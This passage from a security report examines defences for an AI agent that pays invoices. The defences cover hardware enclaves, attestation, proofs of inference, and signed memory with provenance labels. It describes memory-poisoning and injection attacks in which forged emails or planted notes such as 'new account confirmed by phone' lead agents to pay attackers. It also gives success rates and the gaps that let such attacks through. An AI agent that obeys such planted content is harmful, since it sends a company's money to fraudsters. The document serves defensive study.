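where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Zhang and colleagues use M = 32 and k = 4 for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With one altered layer, a check misses with probability 28/32, or 0.875. After 20 independent checks, which take 2,000 tokens, the probability that all have missed is 0.875^20, or about 0.07. The other rows below apply the same formula to larger attacks and to the invoice agent's model, which has 80 layers.

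| Layers | Altered | Sampled | One check misses | Five checks miss | Twenty checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 4 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| 80 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

Zhang and colleagues assume four altered layers in their examples, which makes the check look strong. One altered layer is a fairer assumption, since a single flipped bit can ruin a model. If the invoice agent writes 500 tokens per invoice, it gets five checks, and a single altered layer out of 80 escapes all five 77% of the time. Sampling limits how long tampering can last, but it does little to protect the first payment, which goes out after those five checks. To protect that payment, the company would have to hold it until every layer had passed a check.

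The calculation holds only if the tampering persists and the attacker cannot predict which layers the checker will pick. Rowhammer flips normally meet the first condition because they stay until the server reloads the weights. But an attacker who can write freely to memory could alter a layer for one answer and restore it before the next check. AttestLLM addresses the second condition by choosing the layers inside the enclave.

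The design still trusts the operating system to identify which pages of memory hold the model. Without that assumption, a malicious host could pass clean layers to the checker and run different ones. A monitor in the hypervisor watches those pages and stops the model if something modifies them. It would probably miss a Rowhammer bit flip, which changes a page without writing to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system by retraining four of 32 layers. Those four failed the check and the other 28 passed. They did not test single flipped bits, and some flips might leave all of a layer's signature bits unchanged. The invoice company never changes its weights, so it would do better to hash each sampled layer, which catches any flip in those layers. Neither method would detect an altered matrix library.

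### Signing and tracing agent memory

The agent's records change every day, so there is no published hash to compare them with. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) has whoever writes a record sign it with a private key, and enters each signed record in a log. The log is a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the hashes below it, so altering an old entry changes the hash at the top. To delete a record, the system adds a marker and keeps the original entry.

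A valid signature shows who wrote a record. If an agent summarises a forged email announcing a supplier's new bank account, then signs and saves the summary, the signature is genuine even though the information is false.

MemLineage therefore also stores which earlier texts each record came from. It labels texts from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as an email from a stranger). A new record takes the highest label among its sources, counting only sources whose influence on it exceeds a threshold. In the simplest setting, every text in the agent's context when the record is written has an influence of 1. Other settings use a score between 0 and 1 from a second language model, or calculate the influence from the model's attention values. When the agent tries to make a payment, a gate checks the account number's label and can refuse the payment, ask a person, or substitute a number from a trusted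 source.

In a scripted test, three memory attacks all succeeded with no defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose author had no registered key, while the full system stopped all three. Because each result is one fixed outcome of a script, the test shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often. In a small test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it.

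Ouyang and Hou also used six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. They set the agent up to trust instructions in tool output. All six attacks worked without the gate, and none worked with it. The agent still finished four of the original tasks when the gate could replace the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. Those bills came from the benchmark's own answers, so a company would need an equivalent, such as invoices fetched directly from its bank.

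The checks are cheap, at about 0.2 milliseconds to write a record and 0.7 to verify and label eight retrieved ones. The weak point is the threshold. If no source exceeds it, the new record counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this the conservative choice, although it is the permissive one for security. They show three ways through:

- The agent saves a record without listing the email it came from.
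- The email's influence score is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3.
- The false claim passes through five summaries, with the second model's score starting at 0.9 and falling by 30% each time. The last score is 0.9 × 0.7^4, or about 0.22, again below 0.3.

Stricter settings close all three gaps, but one of those settings also blocks a harmless case in which the user directly stored a reminder to send an email.

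*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) deals with notes that falsely record a safety step as done. In the invoice example, an attacker might plant the note "new account confirmed by phone". The system ignores the note's wording and checks a separate log of steps the agent's own code has carried out. Each log entry contains a keyed hash of the action, its subject, its position and the previous entry's hash. Nobody can compute this hash without a secret key. If the log holds no matching phone call, the agent has to make one.

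Rahman and Kim tested reworded forgeries on three models. Without a defence, the forgeries worked in 295 of 300 trials on GPT-4o, 294 on GPT-4o mini and 133 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the log, none worked, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.3% per model. A filter for suspicious wording let nearly all the forgeries through on the two GPT models and also blocked about a third of legitimate skips. Signing the notes didn't help, because the attacker in these tests controls a plugin with permission to write them.

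The check takes 1.46 milliseconds with 1,000 events in the log, while a call to the model takes about 1.2 seconds. The check protects only the decisions that someone has connected to it. A logged event also counts for its subject indefinitely, so a call that confirmed a supplier's old account could let the agent skip confirming a new one unless the log names the account. The invoice company might do better with the crudest alternative in the paper, carrying out the safety step every time. That also blocked every attack, and new bank accounts are rare enough that the extra calls would add little work.

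Both systems help protect against false text that arrives through ordinary inputs, which an enclave does not stop. Both also trust the whole host. Ouyang and Hou assume that the model's weights are sound and that nobody has compromised the machine, which holds the signing keys and the reference copy of the log's top hash. Rahman and Kim say that their guarantee no longer holds if the log's key leaves the trusted runtime.

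### Testing the claim that software is not enough

Narayan and colleagues make their case for hardware in a few sentences. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A software defence is a program, and its code, keys and data sit in a machine's memory.
2. An attacker at the infrastructure level can change that memory.
3. The attacker can therefore make the defence approve anything.
4. So the final line of defence has to be hardware.

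The argument holds when the defence runs on the machine under attack and the attacker can write to any part of its memory. A malicious administrator could read the secret key of Rahman and Kim's log and add a record of a phone call that nobody made. Forough and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but add that the attacker needs enough privilege below the software.

A tenant who can only flip bits in a GPU cannot rewrite a checker that runs on the main processor without first taking over the host.

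The larger gap is the assumption that the defence and the agent share a machine. If the checker runs somewhere the attacker can't reach, an attacker who controls the agent's server still can't control the verdict. Hardware is then not the only defence left, at least for integrity. The remaining question is whether checking from elsewhere is practical.

### Recomputing answers on another machine

The company could keep a clean copy of the weights on a second machine, run the same invoices through it, and compare the outputs. Comparing the text directly works badly because a language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, so two honest runs differ. Fixing the random numbers helps, but Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that floating-point results also vary with the software and with how the server groups requests. One different token can then change everything after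 it.

*DiFR* treats this variation as the main obstacle. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses it by fixing the random numbers and estimating how likely an honest server would be to pick each token in the answer. The paper considers an attacker who sends weights out by hiding them in the choice of tokens. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. By the paper's estimate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

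These figures are for theft and don't measure how often the method would catch a flipped bit. The method should also flag bugs and other departures from expected behaviour, including altered weights that change an answer. It should likewise catch an altered matrix library or a falsified cache that changes an answer, since the second machine uses neither.

Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the server sends compact hashes of the model's internal values, and the paper reports that a verifier can check them significantly faster than the original run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the model's internal values and then reveals a few of them for checking. On Llama 2 7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds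 and verifying took 12.44 milliseconds. But the method relies on an assumption about neural networks, which the paper calls separability, instead of standard cryptographic assumptions.

The invoice company can probably recompute every answer that moves money. Checking a random 5% of invoices would miss any single fraudulent payment 95% of the time. The second machine, which recomputes the answers, should belong to someone else, since one administrator might otherwise control both machines.

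Recomputation doesn't detect changes to the model's inputs. If the administrator changes a supplier's account number on the disk before the agent reads it, the second machine receives the same false record and gives the same answer. Signatures would help if the key were kept out of the administrator's reach. An employee could sign each supplier's bank details on an office computer, and a payment gate in the office could check the signature. The administrator could then no longer forge a record, but could still restore an old signed one.

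### Comparing providers

A company that doesn't want to run its own checker could send each invoice to two or three providers of the same open model and pay only if they agree. This doubles or triples the inference bill and shows every provider the suppliers' bank details. *VeriLLM* (2025) says that such replication faces significant practical limitations.

Honest providers' answers differ slightly because they run different software and often store the weights at different precision. The company should therefore compare the account number, the amount and the decision to pay, and ignore the wording. Agreement is also weak evidence if the providers share a fault. They may all have downloaded the same poisoned weights, and they will all read the same forged email.

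### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets the company check an answer without a GPU or a copy of the weights. The simplest version is Freivalds' check, which Lim and Yong include as a diagnostic. Suppose the server claims that multiplying matrices W and X gives Y. To test this without repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether W(Xr) equals Yr.

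For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, the full product takes about 512 billion multiplications and the test about 192 million. If both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime near 2 billion, a wrong Y passes at most about once in 2 billion tries. But the checker still needs W. Full proof systems replace W with a short commitment to the weights that the server can't change later, and they also cover steps other than matrix multiplication.

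Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists published systems at roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times for the two with a reported baseline. Most of these figures come from the systems' developers. In the paper's own rerun of one system, zkLLM, it took 25.5 minutes, about 1.9 times the published time for a larger model, though on a different setup.

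Solberg's system proves every step of a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and a false proof has about a 1 in 2^103 chance of passing. This would be too slow for a chatbot. The invoice company could easily wait a minute and a half and spend a few cents before sending money, although its 70-billion-weight model would take longer.

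Besides taking time, the system has to use whole-number arithmetic, and the whole-number version picks the same next token as the usual 16-bit version at only 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests changed by no more than 1.7 points. The proofs also leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, which matters only if the weights are secret. Solberg describes a rival system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs, but by default it checks only one token per proof.

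Proving only part of the computation takes less work, but the sampling formula applies again. Lim and Yong split a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks. The server commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, then proves the two end chunks and three others chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds. If one of the other 161 chunks is false, the chance that it is selected is 3 in 161, or under 2%. Raising the chance of catching it to 95% would take 160 separate audits of the same corruption, but each payment gets only one audit.

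Their work also shows why the server must not be able to predict which chunks it will have to prove. If its own commitments determine the selection, it can fabricate a result, see which chunks are selected, and try again until the false chunk is not among them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. The auditor therefore has to supply a fresh random number after the server has committed.

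| Method | Model | Extra time on the server | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing a few committed values | Llama 2 7B | 5.8 ms to commit | 12.44 ms | about 3.4 MB |
| Full proof, 2024 system (zkLLM) | Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
| Full proof, 2026 system | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Proof of 5 chunks in 163 | Llama 2 70B | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.34 MiB |

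The rows come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they give only the order of magnitude.

### What software achieves against each attacker

Against the six attackers on the invoice agent, software checks alone do the following.

| Attacker | Checks on the same server | Checks on another machine | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the GPU | Catch lasting changes to weights, until the tenant takes over the host | Catch answers that altered weights, code or cache have changed | Spying on data through timing or leftovers |
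| The host's administrator | Nothing reliable | Catch altered answers, and forged records if the signing key is elsewhere | Reading everything; restoring old records |
| Whoever controls the firmware | Nothing reliable | The same as for the administrator | The same |
| A person at the machine | Catch an altered disk; disk encryption protects a stolen one | The same as for the administrator | Reading data between processor and memory |
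| An insider at the model's builder | Nothing; the altered weights match their hash | Perhaps a disagreement with another builder's model | Most deliberate changes in behaviour |
| The chip maker | Nothing reliable | Catch altered answers, if the checker uses another maker's chip | Reading everything |

Software does better than an enclave against the chip maker, because anyone can check a cryptographic proof on a different company's processor.

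Software is weakest at keeping data secret, since every check described here leaves the invoices and bank details readable on the rented server. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted or split between several parties, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times, which they consider impractical for interactive work with large models.

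## Choosing the hardware protection

Enclaves can provide the secrecy that software checks don't, though each product provides a different part of it. The invoice company needs a GPU, which limits its options. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's H100, explains that the GPU's confidential mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine. In practice the company would rent an Intel server with TDX or an AMD server with SEV-SNP.

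All these products combine access control with memory encryption. The hardware checks each memory access and blocks those that come from the host. The processor also encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key the host can't read. Access control stops software on the host from reaching the data, but not a person who reads the chips or wires directly. Encryption hides the data from that person too, but doesn't by itself reveal whether somebody has changed it.

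### Why freshness costs so much

To detect changes, a processor can store a keyed hash beside each block of memory, typically 64 bytes, and check it on every read. An attacker without the key can't compute a valid hash for altered data. But an attacker who copied the block and its hash earlier can put both back, and they will pass the check because the hash still matches the old data.

The processor gives each block a counter, raises it at every write and includes it in the hash, so an old block fails the hash check. The attacker could also restore the old counter, so the processor builds a tree of hashes over the counters, like the one over MemLineage's log, and keeps the top hash on the chip, where the attacker can't reach it. Restoring an old block and its counter then causes a mismatch higher up the tree.

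If each 64-byte block has an 8-byte hash and an 8-byte counter, and each level of the tree groups eight entries from the level below, the hashes take up 1/8 as much space as the data. The counters and the levels above them take up 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …, or 1/7. The total is about 27%, or another 268 GB to protect 1 TB of memory. The tree would have 12 levels, and checking a single random read could need a dozen more reads. A language model reads its weights in order, so neighbouring reads would share most of the tree, but it would still move roughly 27% more data. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text, so most of that extra data would slow it down.

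Intel's original SGX, which protects a single process, had a tree of this kind. The tree covered about 128 MB, shared by all the enclaves on a machine, while the example's weights take up 70 GB. Since 2021, Intel's server processors have allowed up to 512 GB of SGX memory each, and Intel dropped the tree to reach that size. TDX and SEV-SNP have never had one.

These processors instead prevent the host from writing to protected memory, which also stops it from putting old data back. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware detects replay under TDX. That is true when the host attacks through software, but a person who fits an interposer between the processor and its memory can bypass this restriction and return an old block together with its old hash. These protections apply only to memory while the machine is running, and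 none of these processors protects against the reuse of an old disk snapshot.

### The processor designs

With SGX, the invoice company has to trust the least code, because the enclave can consist of the application and a thin library such as Gramine, which stands in for the operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models under both SGX and TDX in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and found SGX much harder to work with when the software is complex. However, Gramine encrypts and checks files automatically. SGX is of little use to the company because NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a virtual machine.

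TDX encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, and a module signed by Intel stands between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. An extra bit marks every memory block that belongs to a confidential virtual machine. If the host overwrites a marked block, the virtual machine's next read fails instead of returning the host's data. In its stronger setting, TDX also keeps a 28-bit keyed hash for each block. Altered data would match the hash by chance about once in 268 million tries. The company has to trust the whole operating system inside the virtual machine. It also has to set up its own disk encryption, which matters for the supplier records.

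SEV-SNP also gives each virtual machine its own key. The hardware checks a table in memory that records who owns each page, and it blocks writes from anyone else, including the hypervisor. It keeps no hash of the memory, so it can't detect a change that gets past this check. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists AMD's older SEV as the requirement and SNP only as a recommended addition, although a later passage names SNP. The company should insist on SNP, because the older versions don't prevent the host from changing memory.

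Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) works in a similar way, with a small monitor managing the protected virtual machines. Arm requires encryption but lets chip makers decide whether to add stronger integrity checks. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) listed CCA among the processor features that could support the GPU, but the 2025 edition lists only Intel's and AMD's. Chrapek and colleagues left Arm out of their tests because cloud providers didn't widely offer it.

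| Design | Encrypts memory | If the host tries to change data | If a person with an interposer puts old data back | Code to trust, besides the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, original | Yes | Blocked | Detected | Application, small library |
| SGX, servers since 2021 | Yes | Blocked | Not detected | Application, small library |
| TDX | Yes | Next read fails | Not detected | Guest operating system, Intel's module |
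| SEV-SNP | Yes | Blocked | Not detected | Guest operating system, AMD's firmware |
| Arm CCA | Yes | Blocked | Depends on the chip | Guest operating system, Arm monitor |
| TrustZone | No | Blocked | Not detected | Secure operating system, drivers, application |

The table describes what the designs promise. Researchers have broken several of these promises in practice.

### A fence without encryption, on a phone

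TrustZone, in the last row, is the protected mode of the Arm processors in most phones. It divides the phone into a normal side, which runs Android or another full operating system, and a secure side, which runs a minimal one. A hardware controller blocks the normal side from accessing up to eight continuous regions of memory but doesn't encrypt them.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, used TrustZone to keep a phone's owner from copying a proprietary model. The model file stays encrypted in storage, and the secure side decrypts it into protected memory. The first difficulty was memory, because an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB, too much to set aside permanently on a phone. But allocating that memory and loading the model for each request added 11.6 seconds before the first word. TZ-LLM shortens this delay by loading the weights in the order the model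 uses them and starting to compute while the rest are still arriving.

The second difficulty was the phone's AI accelerator. Without it, the model took 164 seconds just to read a 512-token prompt. The accelerator's normal driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and the model's owner must trust every line moved to the secure side. Wang and colleagues left scheduling and power control to the normal driver and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only launches the model's own jobs. On a small development board, the first word took 5% to 28% longer on average than without TrustZone, depending on the model and the test, and later words came 1% to 5% more slowly.

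The threat model excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't encrypt it. This is a serious omission, since someone stealing a model from a phone has the phone in hand. NVIDIA's similar choice for its data-centre GPUs is easier to defend.

### One invoice on a confidential GPU

Suppose an invoice arrives while the agent is running in a confidential virtual machine with one H200 GPU. The text starts in the virtual machine's private memory, which the processor encrypts and the GPU can't read. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, encrypts the text again under a key it established with the GPU at start-up, then puts the result in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can access. The GPU copies the encrypted text over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU, then checks it, decrypts it, and stores it in a part of its own memory that the host can't access.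 The model processes the text and builds its cache there, and its answer returns by the same route.

Each message carries a tag computed with the key, so the GPU rejects an altered one. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host recorded an encrypted "pay" verdict for one invoice and sent it again for the next, the count would be wrong and decryption would fail. This gives the link to the GPU the freshness protection that main memory lacks. It adds little overhead because messages arrive in order and a single counter covers each channel.

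The same route works when the serving software moves a cache out of GPU memory to make room, as long as the cache goes to the virtual machine's private memory. If the software then sends the cache to a storage server, the software has to protect it.

To test how well confidential mode isolates an H100 from its host, Gu and colleagues read the GPU's entire 16 MB block of control registers from the host, 4 bytes at a time. Turning confidential mode on reduced the share of reads that returned a value from 7.94% to about 0.025%, or 1,042 of about 4.2 million. NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 registers do.

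Gu and colleagues found more gaps in the messages between the driver and the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves the command queue's read and write positions unencrypted, in memory that the host can change. A host could use this to repeat, skip or reorder commands, though it couldn't forge one. The signal that reports when the GPU has finished erasing memory is also unprotected. They describe these gaps as a possible partial loss of integrity and didn't demonstrate an attack that used them. They couldn't fully inspect the most important route, which carries weights and program code, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

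The company therefore has to trust NVIDIA's driver and CUDA software, plus the firmware on several small processors inside the GPU. NVIDIA signs this firmware, and outsiders can inspect little of it.

The invoice model fits on one GPU, so its data never crosses NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Larger models do use NVLink. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. NVIDIA encrypts it on Blackwell, the next generation. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing weight theft, describes NVLink as encrypted on both generations, which NVIDIA's paper contradicts for Hopper. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose the Hopper traffic, but adds that equipment to decode it may be hard to get.

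### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

Hopper GPUs, including the example's H200, do not encrypt their memory in confidential mode, although the Chronos paper says that confidential GPUs do. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plain text in GPU memory while the GPU works on them, and Chrapek and colleagues also describe the H100's memory as unencrypted. The GPU instead sets aside a protected region of memory and blocks access to it over PCIe. When someone switches confidential mode on or off, the GPU locks its memory and erases it before allowing access again.

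Hopper's memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, with no exposed socket where an attacker could fit an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package to read them, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The lack of memory encryption is therefore a smaller weakness than it sounds, at least for secrecy.

The sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their on-package memory. Chrapek and colleagues say that the B100 does, but they had no B100 to test. According to *CloakLM*, both Hopper and Blackwell control access to their memory without encrypting it, because encrypting every read would be too slow. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell's link encryption in detail but don't claim that its on-package memory is encrypted. They do mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but Nertney used the same words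 about Hopper in 2023, so the phrase doesn't establish whether Blackwell encrypts that memory.

NVIDIA's release notes for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition state that the card encrypts traffic to its external memory. That card uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, where the wires are easier to reach. NVIDIA makes no such claim for the B200 and B300, which suggests that they restrict access to their memory without encrypting it. A buyer should assume so unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing.

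In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises protection across a whole rack of GPUs for Vera Rubin, its newest generation, and lists memory among the things protected. This could mean either that outside access to the memory is blocked or that the memory is encrypted. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* is even less specific, describing data and models as "cryptographically protected" throughout execution.

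| GPU | Its own memory | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Fenced off, in plain text | Encrypted | Plain text |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Fenced off; encryption unconfirmed | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not used; one GPU per virtual machine |
| Vera Rubin | Protected, method unconfirmed | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA |

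### Bit flips under each design

Access control doesn't stop Rowhammer, because the attacker flips bits in protected memory without writing to it, by repeatedly reading nearby rows that it is allowed to read. Protection depends on whether the attacker can access rows physically close enough to the protected ones, and whether any mechanism detects the flipped bits.

Confidential mode helps mainly by keeping other people's programs off the GPU. The attacks on shared workstation cards began with an ordinary program running on the same GPU as the victim. In both of NVIDIA's modes, the provider assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so no other customer can run a program there. Gu and colleagues note that GPU attacks in general become serious once an attacker is inside the virtual machine. The invoice agent should therefore not run model-written code or plugins from strangers where they can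 use the GPU.

The fence won't detect a bit flip in GPU memory. Only error correction can, with the limits that GPUThor exposed. The tags on messages don't help, because they protect the weights on the way to the GPU, and the GPU doesn't check them again afterwards. The host can still reach the unprotected part of GPU memory, and it's an open question whether it could hammer protected rows from there.

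The server's main memory is more exposed, since other customers' virtual machines may use the same memory modules. Here the designs differ:

- The original SGX detects the flip through its tree and locks up the processor until someone restarts it. Someone can abuse this to take the machine down.
- TDX detects it in the stronger setting, and the virtual machine stops. In the weaker setting, TDX checks only the ownership bit, so the company should ask its provider which setting it uses.
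- SEV-SNP, and SGX on servers since 2021, have no check of their own and depend on the server's error correction.
- Arm leaves the choice to the chip maker.
- TrustZone neither encrypts the data nor checks it, so a flip has the same effect as in ordinary memory.

Even without an integrity check, encrypting memory changes the effect of a bit flip. These processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and flipping one encrypted bit turns the whole block into random data when it is decrypted, which randomises eight 16-bit weights. A random 16-bit number has its top exponent bit set half the time, so the chance that at least one of the eight has a magnitude of 2 or more is 1 − (1/2)^8, or 99.6%. In unencrypted memory, a flip in a random position hits a top exponent bit only one time in 16.

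Memory encryption makes an attacker who flips bits more likely to wreck the model and much less able to steer it, because the attacker can't choose the resulting values. Searching for 5 to 25 bits whose flips remove a model's refusals therefore wouldn't work. Page tables benefit too, because the usable flips in GPUBreach moved an entry by a known distance, while a randomised entry would most likely point to an invalid address and crash the program. But the H200 has no memory encryption, so its working copy of the weights doesn't get this benefit.

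### Agents and model inside one boundary

A confidential virtual machine protects the programs inside it from the host, but not from each other. If the company runs one agent to read emails and another to make payments in the same virtual machine, an attacker who took over either one could interfere with the other. Giving each agent its own virtual machine would separate them, but they couldn't share a GPU directly, because each GPU is assigned whole to one virtual machine.

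*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which puts many agents and the model into one SEV-SNP virtual machine connected to an H100. Omega uses an AMD processor feature that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels and enforces the division page by page. A small monitor runs at the highest level, and a second layer below it manages storage, the GPU and the agents. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, each agent in its own sandbox.

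The second layer also intercepts agents' actions. Before an agent calls a tool or messages another agent, Omega checks the action against a policy that the agent can't edit and records it in a tamper-evident log. Long-term agent memory leaves the virtual machine only in encrypted form. The payment gate that Ouyang and Hou designed and the log that Rahman and Kim proposed both assumed an uncompromised host. Omega would let such checks run where the host can't reach them. A poorly written policy could still allow harmful actions, though. For example, a rule that lets the payment agent pay any supplier on file would also let it pay a fraudulent account added to the file through a forged email.

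Bodea and colleagues also had performance reasons for sharing one virtual machine. Starting a separate confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 on one server. They report that Omega matched the speed of an unprotected deployment and cut the delay in messages between agents more than tenfold compared with separate virtual machines.

Sharing means that a flaw in the monitor or the second layer would expose every agent at once. Omega also assumes that components keep behaving as they did when it checked them, and its threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

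### What the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises that confidential inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed. Its benchmark used a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs (HGX B300) and Intel TDX, running an 8-bit Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. A fairer summary is therefore 96%, since 98% is close to the best case. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but the published table omits it.

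The overhead comes mostly from securely launching each piece of GPU work and from encrypting data that enters or leaves the GPU. It shrinks when the GPU does more work per launch. Chrapek and colleagues saw this on a rented H100.

| Setup | Model | Cost of protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra GPUs, TDX | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| One H100, AMD processor | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
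| One Intel processor, SGX, no GPU | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One Intel processor, TDX, no GPU | Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.5–10.7%; about 2% at best | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors, TDX, no GPU | Llama 2 | 12.1–23.8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors, SGX, no GPU | Llama 2 | up to 230% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Document search and its database, TDX | Search models | 6–7% | Chrapek and colleagues |

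The 2% figure requires 64 simultaneous requests, which an invoice agent will rarely have. The large figures come from servers with two processors, where some memory is attached to each. Neither SGX nor TDX placed data near the processor that needed it, and traffic between the processors also has to be encrypted. One Intel setting, which splits each processor's memory into smaller zones, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42% until Chrapek and colleagues switched it off. A poor configuration can add far more overhead than the protection itself.

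In the TDX tests, running in an ordinary virtual machine added 1.8% to 5.4% overhead compared with a bare server. A company renting from a cloud provider already has this overhead. TDX added a further 3.0% to 7.0%. The slowdown was larger for storage. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, a confidential virtual machine completed 28% fewer small random reads per second than an ordinary one and 16% fewer writes, which might matter for a large supplier database but hardly for a few records per invoice.

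The company could also run the model without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues argue that processor enclaves are more mature and offer stricter protection because, unlike the H100, the processor encrypts its memory. With TDX in its stronger setting, the working copy of the weights would be encrypted, and the hardware would detect most bit flips. The company would also no longer have to trust NVIDIA's firmware and drivers.

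The model would run more slowly on processors than on a GPU. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 took more than 200 milliseconds per token on two processors, so a 500-token answer would take at least 100 seconds. An agent that pays invoices can wait that long. For the small Llama 2 model, renting a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as renting processors when there were few requests at a time, but the processors' cost advantage disappeared as prompts grew longer. An agent that reads one short invoice and a few records could reasonably run on processors, while one that fills its context with months of correspondence would need the GPU.

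## Checking the machine before releasing keys

The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and it could start a different one from the one the company ordered. An enclave shields a malicious program from interference just as well as the real agent. The company should therefore encrypt the weights and keep the key with a key broker, a small service it could run in its own office, which releases the key only to a machine that has proved what it is running. The weights of an openly published model aren't secret, but the same procedure can release the agent's bank login and the key that decrypts the supplier records.

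### From start-up to key

On an Intel server, the TDX module hashes the virtual machine's initial contents while the host is creating it. Each stage of the start-up then hashes the next one before running it, including the operating system's kernel and its boot parameters. The hashes go into registers that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

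Changing, removing or reordering a component changes the final measurement. A log lists the components so that the verifier can repeat the calculation. Without this measured boot, the host could start an image with a back door, or the right image with a parameter that opens a debugging console, and nobody outside would know. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that a modified program's measurement changes even if its name stays the same.

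The software in the virtual machine now contacts the broker, which replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The report must contain this number. Otherwise the host could save a good report, replace the software, and then send the saved copy. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a working draft, lists this as a replay attack.

The virtual machine then requests one report from the processor and another from the GPU. The processor's report contains the measurements and a short field, called the report data, where the software puts the challenge. In TDX, the processor authenticates this information with an internal key, and a small Intel enclave checks it and signs the final report. The host carries the data between the processor and the enclave but can't alter it without being detected, according to *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026),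 which describes a system for proving facts about a model.

The H100's report covers its firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on. If the broker released keys without checking this report, the host could attach a GPU with confidential mode off, and the weights would be in memory the host can read. The report must also come from the attached GPU, since the host could present a valid report from a GPU in another machine. PAL*M handles this through the encrypted session that the virtual machine and the GPU set up at start-up. The processor's report also covers this session.

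The host could forge a report containing all the right hashes and sign it with its own key, so the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the chip maker. AMD processors sign the report with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version. AMD certifies that key with an intermediate key, and the intermediate key with its root key.

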